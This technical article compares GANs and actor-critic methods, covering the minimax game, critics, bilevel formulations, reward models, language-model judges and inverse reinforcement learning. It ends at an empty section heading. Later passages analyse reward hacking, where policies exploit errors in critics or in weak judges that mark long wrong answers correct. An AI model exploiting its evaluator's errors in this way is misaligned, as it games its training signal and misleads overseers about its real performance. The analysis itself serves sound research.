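# Generative adversarial networks and actor-critic methods as one adversarial optimization game

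## Generators, discriminators, actors and critics

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together. The generator turns random noise into samples such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from a reference dataset rather than from the generator. Actor-critic methods also train two models, but they belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the total reward an action will bring.

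The two designs come from different fields, but information moves through them in a similar way. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) pointed out that only the discriminator or critic has direct access to the real samples or the rewards, so the generator or actor has to learn from that model's error signals alone. Large language models now often learn in a similar way, with another learned model scoring their responses. "Evaluator" here means any learned model whose score trains another model.

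### The GAN game

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the game as follows. Let z be random noise from a fixed distribution. The generator G, with parameters θ, maps it to a sample G(z; θ). The discriminator D, with parameters ψ, maps any sample x to a number D(x; ψ) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both models act on a single quantity:

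V(θ, ψ) = E[log D(x; ψ)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z; θ); ψ))]

E is the average over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second. Training changes ψ to raise V and changes θ to lower it, so the problem is to find the minimum over θ of the maximum over ψ. This is called a minimax problem, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. The discriminator's task is ordinary classification with two labels, "real" and "generated".

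Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best discriminator for a fixed generator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)) at each point x, where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated samples. Where real samples are twice as dense as generated ones, the output is 2/3. If the two distributions match, the output is 1/2 everywhere and V equals −log 4, the lowest value the generator can reach against an optimal discriminator. The proof that training converges to this point assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that each update changes the generated distribution directly. In practice, training updates the weights of neural networks instead, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the proof then does not apply. In their experiments, they alternated one discriminator step with one generator step.

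They also changed the generator's objective from minimizing log(1 − D) to maximizing log D. Early in training, the samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves log(1 − D) nearly flat. If D is a logistic function of a raw score u, so that D = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the gradient that raises u has size D when minimizing log(1 − D) and 1 − D when maximizing log D. The minimax loss therefore gives its weakest signal to the generator's worst samples. For a sample with D = 0.01, the two gradients are 0.01 and 0.99.

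The replacement, the non-saturating loss, therefore trains the generator to maximize log D(G(z; θ); ψ). Goodfellow and colleagues reported that it keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients early in training. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the change is a heuristic, and that the game is no longer zero-sum and cannot be described by a single value function. The version of the GAN that practitioners run thus differs from the minimax game in the theorems.

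### Rewards, returns and the critic

At each step in reinforcement learning, the system takes an action a in state s, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a next state s′. The policy is the rule that picks actions. A stochastic policy π(a | s; θ) gives each action a probability, and a deterministic policy μ(s; θ) returns one action. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.90 to the return. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

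The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A critic is a learned approximation of it, Q(s, a; w), with parameters w. The critic could wait for whole episodes to end and fit the returns that came out, but most critics use a shortcut. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state and action, a relation known as the Bellman equation. This gives a regression target after a single step:

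y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′; θ); w)

Training then reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a; w) and y. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate for the next step is 5, the target is 5.5, so training raises a current estimate of 5.0. Because the target depends on the critic's own estimate, an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it. The target also depends on the actor, so it shifts when the policy changes. Practical systems usually take the next value from a slowly updated copy of the critic, called the target network. The discriminator's labels don't depend on its own output, because they record whether each sample was drawn from the dataset.

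The actor can improve by moving its action in whatever direction raises the critic's prediction. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that this rule follows the exact gradient of the expected return when the critic's prediction is the true Q. Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, but the formula needs no term for that change. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used neural networks for both actor and critic. Their algorithm, DDPG, solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings for every task.

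A generator step with the non-saturating loss and an actor step of this kind look like this, with α as the step size and the evaluator held still while θ changes:

| | Generator step | Actor step |
|---|---|---|
| Draw an input | noise z | state s |
| Compute the output | x = G(z; θ) | a = μ(s; θ) |
| Score the output | log D(x; ψ) | Q(s, a; w) |
| Find the slope of the score | ∇x log D(x; ψ) | ∇a Q(s, a; w) |
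| Update | θ ← θ + α ∇θG(z; θ) ∇x log D(x; ψ) | θ ← θ + α ∇θμ(s; θ) ∇a Q(s, a; w) |

Suppose the generator and the actor each add θ to their input, θ is 1, and the input is 0.5, so both output 1.5. If log D falls by 0.4 per unit of output at that point and Q falls by 1.0, the same update rule with a step size of 0.1 moves θ to 0.96 in the generator and to 0.90 in the actor.

This calculation uses only the evaluator's slope, which can be badly wrong even when its values are nearly right. An error of at most 0.01 that oscillates once every 0.01 units of action has slopes above 6, enough to overwhelm the true slope of −1.0 in the example. Silver and colleagues warned that a learned critic's gradient may not point in a direction that increases the true return. Goodfellow and colleagues had a related concern about discriminators. They concluded that GAN training might be inefficient because adversarial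 examples, which are inputs built by following a classifier's gradient, show that networks can confidently recognize a class in images that have none of its visible features.

### Gradient through the evaluator, or score as reward

Both steps in the table send a gradient back through the evaluator into the output and from there into θ, so the output must vary smoothly with θ. Images and motor torques can vary this way, but text cannot, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a finite list with no values in between. Goodfellow and colleagues noted from the start that GANs could not model discrete data for this reason.

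The alternative treats the score as a reward for a sampled output. Let p(y; θ) be the probability of output y and f(y) its score. Because the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p,

∇θ E[f(y)] = E[f(y) ∇θ log p(y; θ)]

so one can draw outputs, score them, and raise the probability of each in proportion to its score. The derivative of f never appears. The method goes by the names REINFORCE and score-function estimator.

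For example, suppose a model gives response A with probability 0.25 and response B with probability 0.75, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the expected score is the probability of A, and its true derivative is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Drawing A gives an estimate of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, and drawing B gives 0. The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1875, although neither estimate is close to it. Subtracting a baseline, here the mean score of 0.25, from both scores changes the estimates to 0.5625 and 0.0625, which keeps their average the same but reduces their spread.

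Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, compare the score-function and pathwise estimators of the same gradient. The score-function estimator works under looser conditions, including discrete outputs and discontinuous scores, but tends to be noisier, often in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the estimators on simple functions and finds that the pathwise estimator can become the noisier one as the function grows more sharply peaked. A learned evaluator changes shape throughout training, so the noise in the other model's updates changes with it. In reinforcement learning, Silver and colleagues connected the two estimators by proving that the policy gradient of a stochastic policy converges to the deterministic policy gradient as the policy's randomness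 goes to zero.

GANs and reinforcement learning can therefore use the same methods to estimate gradients. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trains a text generator as a GAN by treating the discriminator's output on a finished sequence as a reward. To assign credit to earlier tokens, it completes each partial sequence several times and averages the scores. Many actor-critic methods likewise multiply ∇θ log π(a | s; θ) by the critic's estimate and never differentiate the critic with respect to the action. In some of them, the critic supplies only the baseline, and the return comes from real rewards. Pfau and Vinyals observed that even a poor critic is useful in this case, because no baseline can bias the gradient. Problems like those of GANs arise when the critic's estimate replaces the return.

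The generator's update method determines which findings about GANs can carry over to a language model. A gradient penalty adds a cost on the slope of D with respect to its input, but a model trained on D's scores never uses that slope. The same limit applies to the explanation of GAN instability in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018), in which the discriminator keeps a slope at the real data and pushes a correct generator away from it. Techniques that backpropagate through the discriminator's learning steps also need, in their usual form, outputs that vary smoothly with θ. Other findings concern the average direction of the two updates, or the scores themselves, and these can apply to either kind of update. In both cases, two jointly trained models can circle each other, one can learn faster than the other, outputs can lose variety,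 and selection by estimated value can favour overestimates.

### Reward models and language-model judges

For most requests to a language model, no environment provides a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who used human comparisons of short clips of behaviour to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

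For a prompt c, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the usual loss, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets it out, is

−log σ(R(c, y⁺) − R(c, y⁻))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between the scores means a predicted preference of 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing: the scores rank responses and have no absolute zero. The language model, now in the role of policy, then learns to maximize R minus a penalty β times its KL divergence from a reference model, a measure of how far its distribution of responses has moved.

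A reward model stands in for the reward, whereas a critic predicts a return made up of rewards that come from elsewhere and keep correcting its predictions. Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF, normally also trains a critic, which learns to predict the reward model's scores, including their errors.

A language-model judge is a language model that grades responses to a prompt. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge answers True or False for each criterion in a list, and each True earns a preset reward. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes judges that choose between two responses and are themselves trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the choice matches a known label. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used grades from 0 to 9 and averaged them,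 weighting each grade by the probability the judge gave it, so a judge that gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% returned 7.4.

Finer grades matter because those experiments trained with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to one prompt (eight in this case) and rewards each relative to the others. If a judge gives every response in a group the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks how often this happens. Much as with a saturated discriminator, an evaluator that rejects everything equally gives no direction, even if the rejections are correct. Wrong scores do more damage than equal ones. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may mark very long incorrect answers as correct, and that the policy then learns to exploit the mistake.

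Judges and reward models also differ from discriminators in when they learn. A GAN's discriminator trains alongside the generator, updating on its latest samples. A reward model commonly finishes learning before the policy starts training, then stays fixed. Some projects fall in between. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes rounds in which developers refine the reward model with the updated language model and new human feedback.

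In the table above, the generator and the actor follow the same rule. Pfau and Vinyals went further and built a setting in which a GAN becomes a modified actor-critic method. But the table leaves out half of each procedure, which is how the discriminator or critic is trained. A discriminator learns to tell the generator's samples from real ones, while a critic learns to predict the reward that the actor's choices will bring. How closely the two procedures match depends on how much this difference changes training.

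## How a GAN can be written as an actor-critic method

Pfau and Vinyals start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of a task with states, actions and rewards. In their MDP, an action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly displays either the actor's image or a real image from the dataset. The reward is 1 if the displayed image is real and 0 if the actor made it. The critic learns to predict the reward from the displayed image.

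A discriminator has the same task as the critic. If the environment shows a real image half the time and a generated one otherwise, the expected reward for a displayed image x is the probability that x is real, p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)). This is also the output of the optimal discriminator. An ordinary actor-critic method in this environment would still differ from a GAN in several ways, and Pfau and Vinyals list the changes that make the two identical.

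The actor has to be blind, meaning that it receives no information about the state. Otherwise, it could copy the real image. The actor can still learn because the environment is stateless, so the image displayed now has no effect on anything later. With no next state, the term γQ(s′, a′) drops out of the critic's target, which leaves a label of 0 or 1.

The critic's loss also changes from squared error to the discriminator's cross-entropy, which is −log Q for a real image and −log(1 − Q) for a generated one. The same prediction minimizes both losses. For example, if the reward is 1 in 30% of the cases where a particular image is shown, that prediction is 0.3.

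The next change rescales the actor's gradient. An actor follows ∇x Q, the slope of the critic's prediction, whereas a minimax generator follows the slope of the discriminator's loss. By the chain rule, the second slope is the first multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to Q, which is 1/(1 − Q) for a generated image. This factor is always positive, so both slopes point in the same direction. It is 1.01 at Q = 0.01 and 10 at Q = 0.9. The non-saturating loss has the factor 1/Q instead, which is 100 at Q = 0.01.

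Finally, the actor's parameters must stay fixed whenever the environment shows a real image, because the critic's gradient at that image is unrelated to the actor's output. One way to ensure this is to set the critic's gradient with respect to the action to zero whenever the reward is 1.

### Why the two players oppose each other

The actor in this environment cannot affect its reward, because the reward depends only on whether the displayed image is real, and that is chosen at random. The expected reward is therefore 0.5 for every policy, and the true policy gradient (the gradient of the actual expected return with respect to θ) is zero everywhere.

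However, the critic's slope is usually not zero. Suppose only two images, A and B, are possible, and 80% of the real images are A. The table gives the optimal critic's predictions for three generators.

| Generator's share of A | Predicted reward for A | Predicted reward for B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

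With the first generator, 62% of the displayed A images are real, so the prediction is correct. But producing more A images doesn't make the environment display real images more often. Pfau and Vinyals explain this in terms of causation. From examples alone, a critic can't learn that the actor has no effect on the reward, so it assigns high values to features that merely predict reward. The actor moves towards those features, the reward stays the same, and the critic then lowers their value. In the table, once the generator has moved all the way to A, B has the higher value.

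The opposition between the two losses follows from the reward being 0 for every generated image. The actor is trained to raise the predicted reward, Q, and the critic is trained to predict the reward accurately. The critic's loss on a generated image is −log(1 − Q), which increases with Q, so any step that raises the predictions for the actor's images also raises the critic's loss on them. Pfau and Vinyals contrast this with ordinary actor-critic learning, in which the two losses are complementary and the updates would ideally be orthogonal.

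The end point is also unusual because it is a whole distribution, whereas a fully observable MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. The 80% generator gets no more reward than the others, but training can stop there because the critic now predicts the same reward for both images.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, derives GANs from a different reinforcement-learning setup. A controller produces outputs, and a second network predicts their effects. The controller's reward is the second network's prediction error, so the two networks are explicitly opposed. To obtain a GAN, Schmidhuber makes the controller blind, limits each trial to one step, and has the environment return 1 if the output belongs to the dataset and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, an exact copy of a training image would count as 1, whereas GAN training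 labels it 0 because the generator made it. Schmidhuber considers actor-critic methods less closely related to GANs because they contain no explicit minimax game, although he accepts that a GAN can be seen as a modified actor-critic method.

### The two methods as bilevel problems

A bilevel problem is an optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution of another. Pfau and Vinyals write both methods in this form. The evaluator minimizes a loss F, and the generator or actor minimizes a loss f. In the table, d is any measure of the difference between a target and a prediction, y is the expected value of r + γQ(s′, a′; w), and s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action.

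| | GAN | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's loss F | −E[log D(x; ψ)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z; θ); ψ))] | E[d(y, Q(s, a; w))] |
| Generator's or actor's loss f | −E[log D(G(z; θ); ψ)] | −E[Q(s₀, a₀; w)] |

The two versions of f differ only by a logarithm and by what the evaluator takes as input. The important difference is in F, whose second term in a GAN is the minimax generator's loss with its sign reversed. The critic's F has no such term, and its target contains a reward that can change with the action.

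A one-step task with squared error shows the effect. Let r(a) be the reward for action a, so the critic's loss at a is (r − Q)². If the actor takes a small step proportional to the slope Q′, this loss changes in proportion to 2(r − Q)(r′ − Q′)Q′, where r′ is the slope of the true reward. For a generated image in the GAN environment, r and r′ are both 0, so the expression becomes 2Q(Q′)², which is never negative, and the actor's step can't reduce the critic's loss to first order. In a task where the critic predicts the current action's reward correctly, r − Q is 0 and the step leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

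Researchers disagree about which problem should be the outer one and which the inner. Pfau and Vinyals make the evaluator's problem the outer one, although the minimax formula for GANs puts the generator's there. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the actor's problem the outer one and the critic's the inner one, on the grounds that the critic exists only to help the actor. *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) uses the same order and shows that if the critic is linear in its parameters, the inner problem can become a convex quadratic, which is easy to solve.

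The order affects the solution. The best generator for a fixed discriminator always produces the single image with the highest score, while the best discriminator for a fixed generator gives the density ratio above. Common algorithms often follow neither order. Prakash and colleagues note that Proximal Policy Optimization, for example, updates both models simultaneously, which corresponds to a game where neither player moves first.

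### Tasks in which actions change the reward

In an ordinary control task, the action does affect the reward. Suppose the reward is −(a − 2)² and the actor chooses a = 1. The reward is −1 and its slope is 2, so a step of size 0.1 moves the action to 1.2 and raises the reward to −0.64. The new data then support a higher value for the new action. In the GAN environment, training after the same kind of step would lower the critic's prediction.

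Having one-step episodes doesn't make a GAN adversarial. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes supervised regression as an actor-critic problem that also has one-step episodes, where the reward is the negative distance between the output and the correct label. Regression isn't adversarial, because better outputs get a higher reward.

An inaccurate critic can make the actor and critic partly adversarial again. The slope of a learned critic is the true slope plus the slope of its error. In the GAN environment the true slope is zero, so the generator follows only the slope of the error, while a control policy follows both. Where the error dominates, the policy moves to an overrated action and receives less than predicted. The critic then lowers its estimate, much as a discriminator would. Pfau and Vinyals warn of a worse case, in which a policy following a wrong critic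 stops exploring and so never collects the data that would correct the critic.

This risk comes partly from how critics learn. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) points out that critics are usually trained to predict value accurately, even though the actor uses the critic's gradient. More recent methods still rely on that gradient. In *VINE* (2026), the actor is a generative model that builds an action over several steps, and the critic's gradient has to pass back through all of them, which makes the policy harder to optimize.

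Accurate rewards don't guarantee convergence either. Prakash and colleagues give a one-step decision problem in which updating the actor and critic simultaneously makes them cycle.

### Tasks with many steps

In longer tasks, the critic's target again includes the next-step term, so the critic's errors can feed into its own training even if the actor stays fixed. GANs don't have this problem. So although any GAN can be written as a modified actor-critic method, this construction does not turn a control task with many steps into a GAN.

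It is possible to turn such a task into a minimax game by replacing the critic. Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting the Actor with Dual Critic*, start from the fact that the optimal value of a state must be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted next value, whatever the action. This leads to the objective

L(V, α, π) = (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + Σ α(s) π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)]

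where V assigns a value to each state, α is a distribution over states, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The actor controls α and π and tries to raise L, while V tries to lower it. The bracket is positive when V(s) is too low for what action a would bring. The actor gains by putting weight on those cases, and V responds by raising its value there. At the solution, π is the optimal policy and V is its value function.

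Dai and colleagues call V a "dual critic" because it estimates the value of the optimal policy, whereas an ordinary critic estimates the value of the current one. They call the training cooperative because both players act on a single objective, though in opposite directions. With finite states and actions and a separate parameter for each entry, the one-step objective is convex in one player and concave in the other, a structure for which convergence guarantees exist. Those guarantees no longer hold with neural networks, and Dai and colleagues report that direct optimization can then perform poorly. Their algorithm adds a penalty that keeps V close to returns observed under an earlier policy, and it solves for V again before each actor update.

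### Discrete outputs

The construction assumes an image whose pixels can change smoothly. *ACtuAL* (Goyal, Ke and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to text by keeping the discriminator and adding a separate critic. The discriminator learns to distinguish complete generated sequences from real ones, and its score on a finished sequence is the only reward. The critic learns to predict that final score after each token, using its own prediction one token later as the target. The generator then raises the probability of tokens with high predicted values. The critic's predictions replace SeqGAN's repeated completions, which assign credit to individual tokens but can give very noisy gradients.

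In this system, the discriminator now provides the reward instead of acting as the critic. The generator can now affect its reward because the same discriminator gives different tokens different scores, so the policy gradient is generally nonzero while the discriminator stays fixed. The critic helps the generator by predicting those scores. The discriminator opposes the generator by changing the reward each time it trains on the generator's new outputs.

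The gains were small. On word-level text from the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, the negative log-likelihood on test data fell from 152.9 to 149.4 (lower is better). At the character level, it fell from 1.38 to 1.34 bits per character on the same corpus and from 1.41 to 1.39 on Text8, which consists of Wikipedia text. On Chinese poems, it fell from 32.15 to 31.83 on test data but rose from 29.79 to 32.72 on training data, which suggests that the method mainly reduced overfitting.

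It is also hard to tell how much of this came from the discriminator. The baseline in every comparison was teacher forcing, which trains a model to predict each next token of a real text. Goyal and colleagues pre-trained the generator in the same way, and they got their best results by keeping a likelihood term, with a weight of 0.1, in the adversarial phase. They found that pre-training both the generator and the critic was essential, as was a penalty that keeps the critic's values for different tokens close together. Their results support using a critic in adversarial text training, but they don't show that adversarial feedback alone can train a language model.

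### GANs and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function that would explain a set of demonstrations. In the same year as the Pfau and Vinyals construction, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that one method for doing this is equivalent to a particular kind of GAN. The discriminator also takes the place of the reward in this result.

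The method assumes that an expert produces a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) with probability

p(τ; ψ) = exp(−c(τ; ψ)) / Z

so that costly trajectories are exponentially less likely. Here c is the learned cost, and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories. In most tasks, Z is too large to compute. An algorithm called guided cost learning therefore trains a policy q to sample trajectories, uses the samples to estimate Z, and alternates between improving the cost and improving the policy.

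To turn this into a GAN, Finn and colleagues use the known probability q(τ) inside the discriminator:

D(τ) = p(τ; ψ) / (p(τ; ψ) + q(τ))

This is the formula for the optimal discriminator, with the model's estimate in place of the true data density. The proof has three parts. The value of Z that minimizes the discriminator's loss is the same estimate of Z that guided cost learning uses. At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost parameters equals guided cost learning's gradient, provided that the weights in the estimate of Z count as constants. And if the generator's loss is the sum of the minimax and non-saturating losses, then for each trajectory it equals

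log(1 − D) − log D = log q(τ) + c(τ; ψ) + log Z

so minimizing its average means finding low-cost trajectories while keeping the policy as random as possible. Guided cost learning trains its policy on the same objective.

The formula for p also defines an energy-based model, which gives each sample an energy and makes low-energy samples more probable. The learned cost is the energy, so the same GAN can train energy-based models of images or other data, as long as the generator's probabilities are available. Language models that generate one token at a time provide these probabilities, but standard image generators do not.

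An ordinary discriminator's best output changes whenever the generator changes. When q is known, the discriminator only has to learn p, and the best p matches the data whatever the generator does. Finn and colleagues suggest that this could make training much more stable, but their paper doesn't test it experimentally. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for a discriminator that contains an explicit distribution. For any generator, the best choice of that distribution is the expert's own, so it is also the best generator.

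*Conditional Policy Generator for Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization* (2025) lists these results together as links between GANs and reinforcement learning, but Pfau and Vinyals treat the discriminator as a critic, while Finn and colleagues treat it as a cost. Pfau and Vinyals acknowledge that their result covers all GANs but only one particular MDP, while that of Finn and colleagues covers guided cost learning in general but only one extension of GANs.

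### Identities, resemblances and shared techniques

Parts of the analogy hold exactly under certain conditions. When the generator and the actor both send gradients through the evaluator, they apply the same chain rule, up to a positive scaling factor. In the image-display environment, the optimal critic is the optimal discriminator. When the generator's density is known and built into the discriminator, GAN training is guided cost learning.

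Other parts of the comparison are only resemblances. A generator that produces only a few kinds of image looks like a policy that stops exploring, and both fields report unstable training. But similar symptoms can have different causes. Instability in actor-critic methods, for example, can come from the critic learning from its own predictions. A remedy from one field therefore needs testing in the other. Pfau and Vinyals collected the main stabilizing techniques known in 2016. "No" in the table means that nobody had shown a benefit by then.

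| Technique | What it does | GANs | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing learning | Pauses one model when it gets too far ahead | yes | yes |
| Label smoothing | Replaces labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values | yes | no |
| Historical averaging | Penalizes parameters for moving far from their past average | yes | no |
| Minibatch discrimination | Lets the discriminator judge a whole batch of samples together | yes | no |
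| Batch normalization | Rescales activations inside the network using batch statistics | yes | yes |
| Target networks | Take the critic's next-step value from a fixed or slowly changing copy | not applicable | yes |
| Replay buffers | Reuse stored data from earlier in training | no | yes |
| Entropy regularization | Rewards the policy for staying random | no | yes |
| Compatibility | Restricts the critic so that it doesn't bias the policy gradient | no | yes |

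Only two of the nine techniques had worked in both fields, and for one of them, freezing, the evidence from actor-critic learning was a personal communication. The table records what researchers had reported, without any controlled comparison. Pfau and Vinyals themselves tried a replay buffer with GANs but couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions.

Pfau and Vinyals expected several other techniques to transfer between GANs and actor-critic methods. Label smoothing could help when rewards are 0 or 1 and the critic's gradients vanish. Judging whole batches could encourage exploration when a policy's entropy is too hard to compute. Target networks have no use in a plain GAN, but Pfau and Vinyals thought they could help in other multilevel problems that include a conventional critic. Goyal and colleagues later used a target network for the separate critic in their text model,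 along with a slowly updated copy of the generator.

Compatibility is the actor-critic technique least likely to transfer to GANs. For a deterministic policy, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a compatible critic as one that is linear in its parameters w and uses the features aᵀ∇θμ(s; θ), which describe how the action changes with the policy's parameters. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that the critic must approximate the gradient of the true value function. In the GAN environment that gradient is zero, so such a critic would give the generator nothing to learn from. Pfau and Vinyals conclude that an adversarial critic is generally better for a GAN than a compatible one.

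## Evaluators that seek accuracy and evaluators that oppose

Whether an evaluator works against the model it scores depends on where its training labels come from. A GAN discriminator's labels record whether each sample came from the training data or the generator, regardless of the sample's quality. A critic's label is the return that followed an action, and a good action leads to a high return whichever policy chose it. A frozen judge isn't updated while the policy trains, so it gets no new labels.

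| | Critic | Discriminator | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The return that follows an action | Whether an output came from the reference data | None now; earlier, often human preferences |
| Output at its optimum | The expected return of each action | The share of real samples among outputs like this one | Whatever it had learned when updates stopped |
| Signal once the trained model succeeds | Still ranks actions | The same score for every output | The same ranking as at the start |

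Developers can also freeze a critic or a discriminator, since freezing concerns when an evaluator is updated. This removes one of the two players and makes the other's training ordinary maximization. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) points out that for a fixed discriminator, the generator's objective is linear in its distribution, because each output adds its probability times its score. Any distribution that produces only top-scoring outputs is therefore optimal, whether it contains one output or thousands, so the score itself doesn't favour variety.

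### The optimal discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues derive the optimal discriminator one point at a time. At a given x, write a for p_data(x) and b for p_G(x). The part of V that depends on the output D at that point is

a log D + b log(1 − D)

Its derivative is a/D − b/(1 − D), which is zero when a(1 − D) = bD. Solving for D gives a/(a + b), or

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. The derivation assumes that the discriminator can take a separate value at every x, as an exercise in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* states. A neural network can't quite do this, because changing its output at one point also changes it at others.

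When the generator succeeds, a equals b everywhere and D* is 1/2. Goodfellow and colleagues also put D* back into V and obtain

V = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_G)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Against an optimal discriminator, the generator can lower V only by reducing this difference.

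The score therefore measures difference from the reference, not quality. Suppose 10% of the essays in a reference collection are excellent and the rest are ordinary, while a generator writes excellent essays half the time. The optimal discriminator gives an excellent essay a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an ordinary one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Training on these scores makes the generator write fewer excellent essays, until only 10% are excellent and both kinds score 0.5. Early in training, outputs that differ more from the reference are usually worse, because the generator's most obvious differences are faults.

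Trained discriminators depart from this formula. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives the value 1/2 only for points where real or generated samples can occur, and notes that in practice a discriminator learns from a finite dataset. Two images are almost never identical, so a large enough network can memorize which ones are real and score them near 1 even after the distributions match. Goodfellow and colleagues cited overfitting as one reason not to train the discriminator to completion between generator steps.

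### The critic after the actor has converged

In the earlier task with reward −(a − 2)², the best action is 2. An accurate critic predicts 0 for that action, −0.25 for 1.5 and −1 for 1, and these predictions remain correct after the actor has settled on 2. If a disturbance moves the action to 1.5, the critic's slope there is +1, which pushes the action back up without further training the critic. If a generator drifts away from equilibrium, the optimal discriminator's constant output of 1/2 has zero slope, so the discriminator must first train on the changed outputs before it can correct the generator.

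The critic can rank actions only if its data and design allow it to. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-step example in which the reward for action θ is −θ²/5 and the critic's prediction is wθ, a straight line through zero. The critic fits only the reward for the actor's current action. At the equilibrium, θ and w are both 0, so the critic predicts 0 for every action, just as a successful GAN's discriminator gives every sample the same score.

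The same example shows that instability does not require opposition. The critic only reduces its squared error, yet under ordinary gradient updates the two parameters circle the equilibrium many times before reaching it. Zheng and colleagues classify actor-critic learning as a general-sum game, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Circling can occur in both general-sum and zero-sum games, and the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian show precisely why.

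### The argument that an actor plays against its critic

Even if a critic only aims for accuracy, one can argue that the actor treats it as an opponent:

1. Training changes the actor in whatever way raises the critic's score.
2. The score of an action is its true value plus an error.
3. Some of the actions within the actor's reach have large positive errors.
4. Training therefore moves the actor towards actions with large positive errors.

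The first premise describes deterministic policy gradients exactly, but not methods where the critic supplies only a baseline. It can hold even if the actor has no representation of the critic. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that the adversary might be a fairly simple optimization process such as gradient descent. The second premise is true by definition.

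Spinning Up's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, part of an educational guide to reinforcement learning, supports the third premise. It describes a common failure of DDPG in which the critic starts to overestimate values dramatically and the policy then breaks "because it exploits the errors in the Q-function". The FAR.AI essay adds an example from the board game Go, where an adversarial policy trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a superhuman program, beat it 97% of the time. KataGo is a player, so this is only indirect evidence about critics, but it shows that a program can perform well on average and still have errors that a search can find.

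The harm the conclusion implies depends on the size of the critic's errors. If no error is larger than ε, the action with the highest score has a true value within 2ε of the best available, because its score is at least that of the best action and each of the two scores is off by at most ε. For example, if the errors are below 0.1, an actor that chooses the highest-scoring action loses at most 0.2 in true value. The harm can be large when no such limit holds over all the actions the actor can reach, as when the critic was trained on only a small part of them.

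### Why the critic is not an opponent

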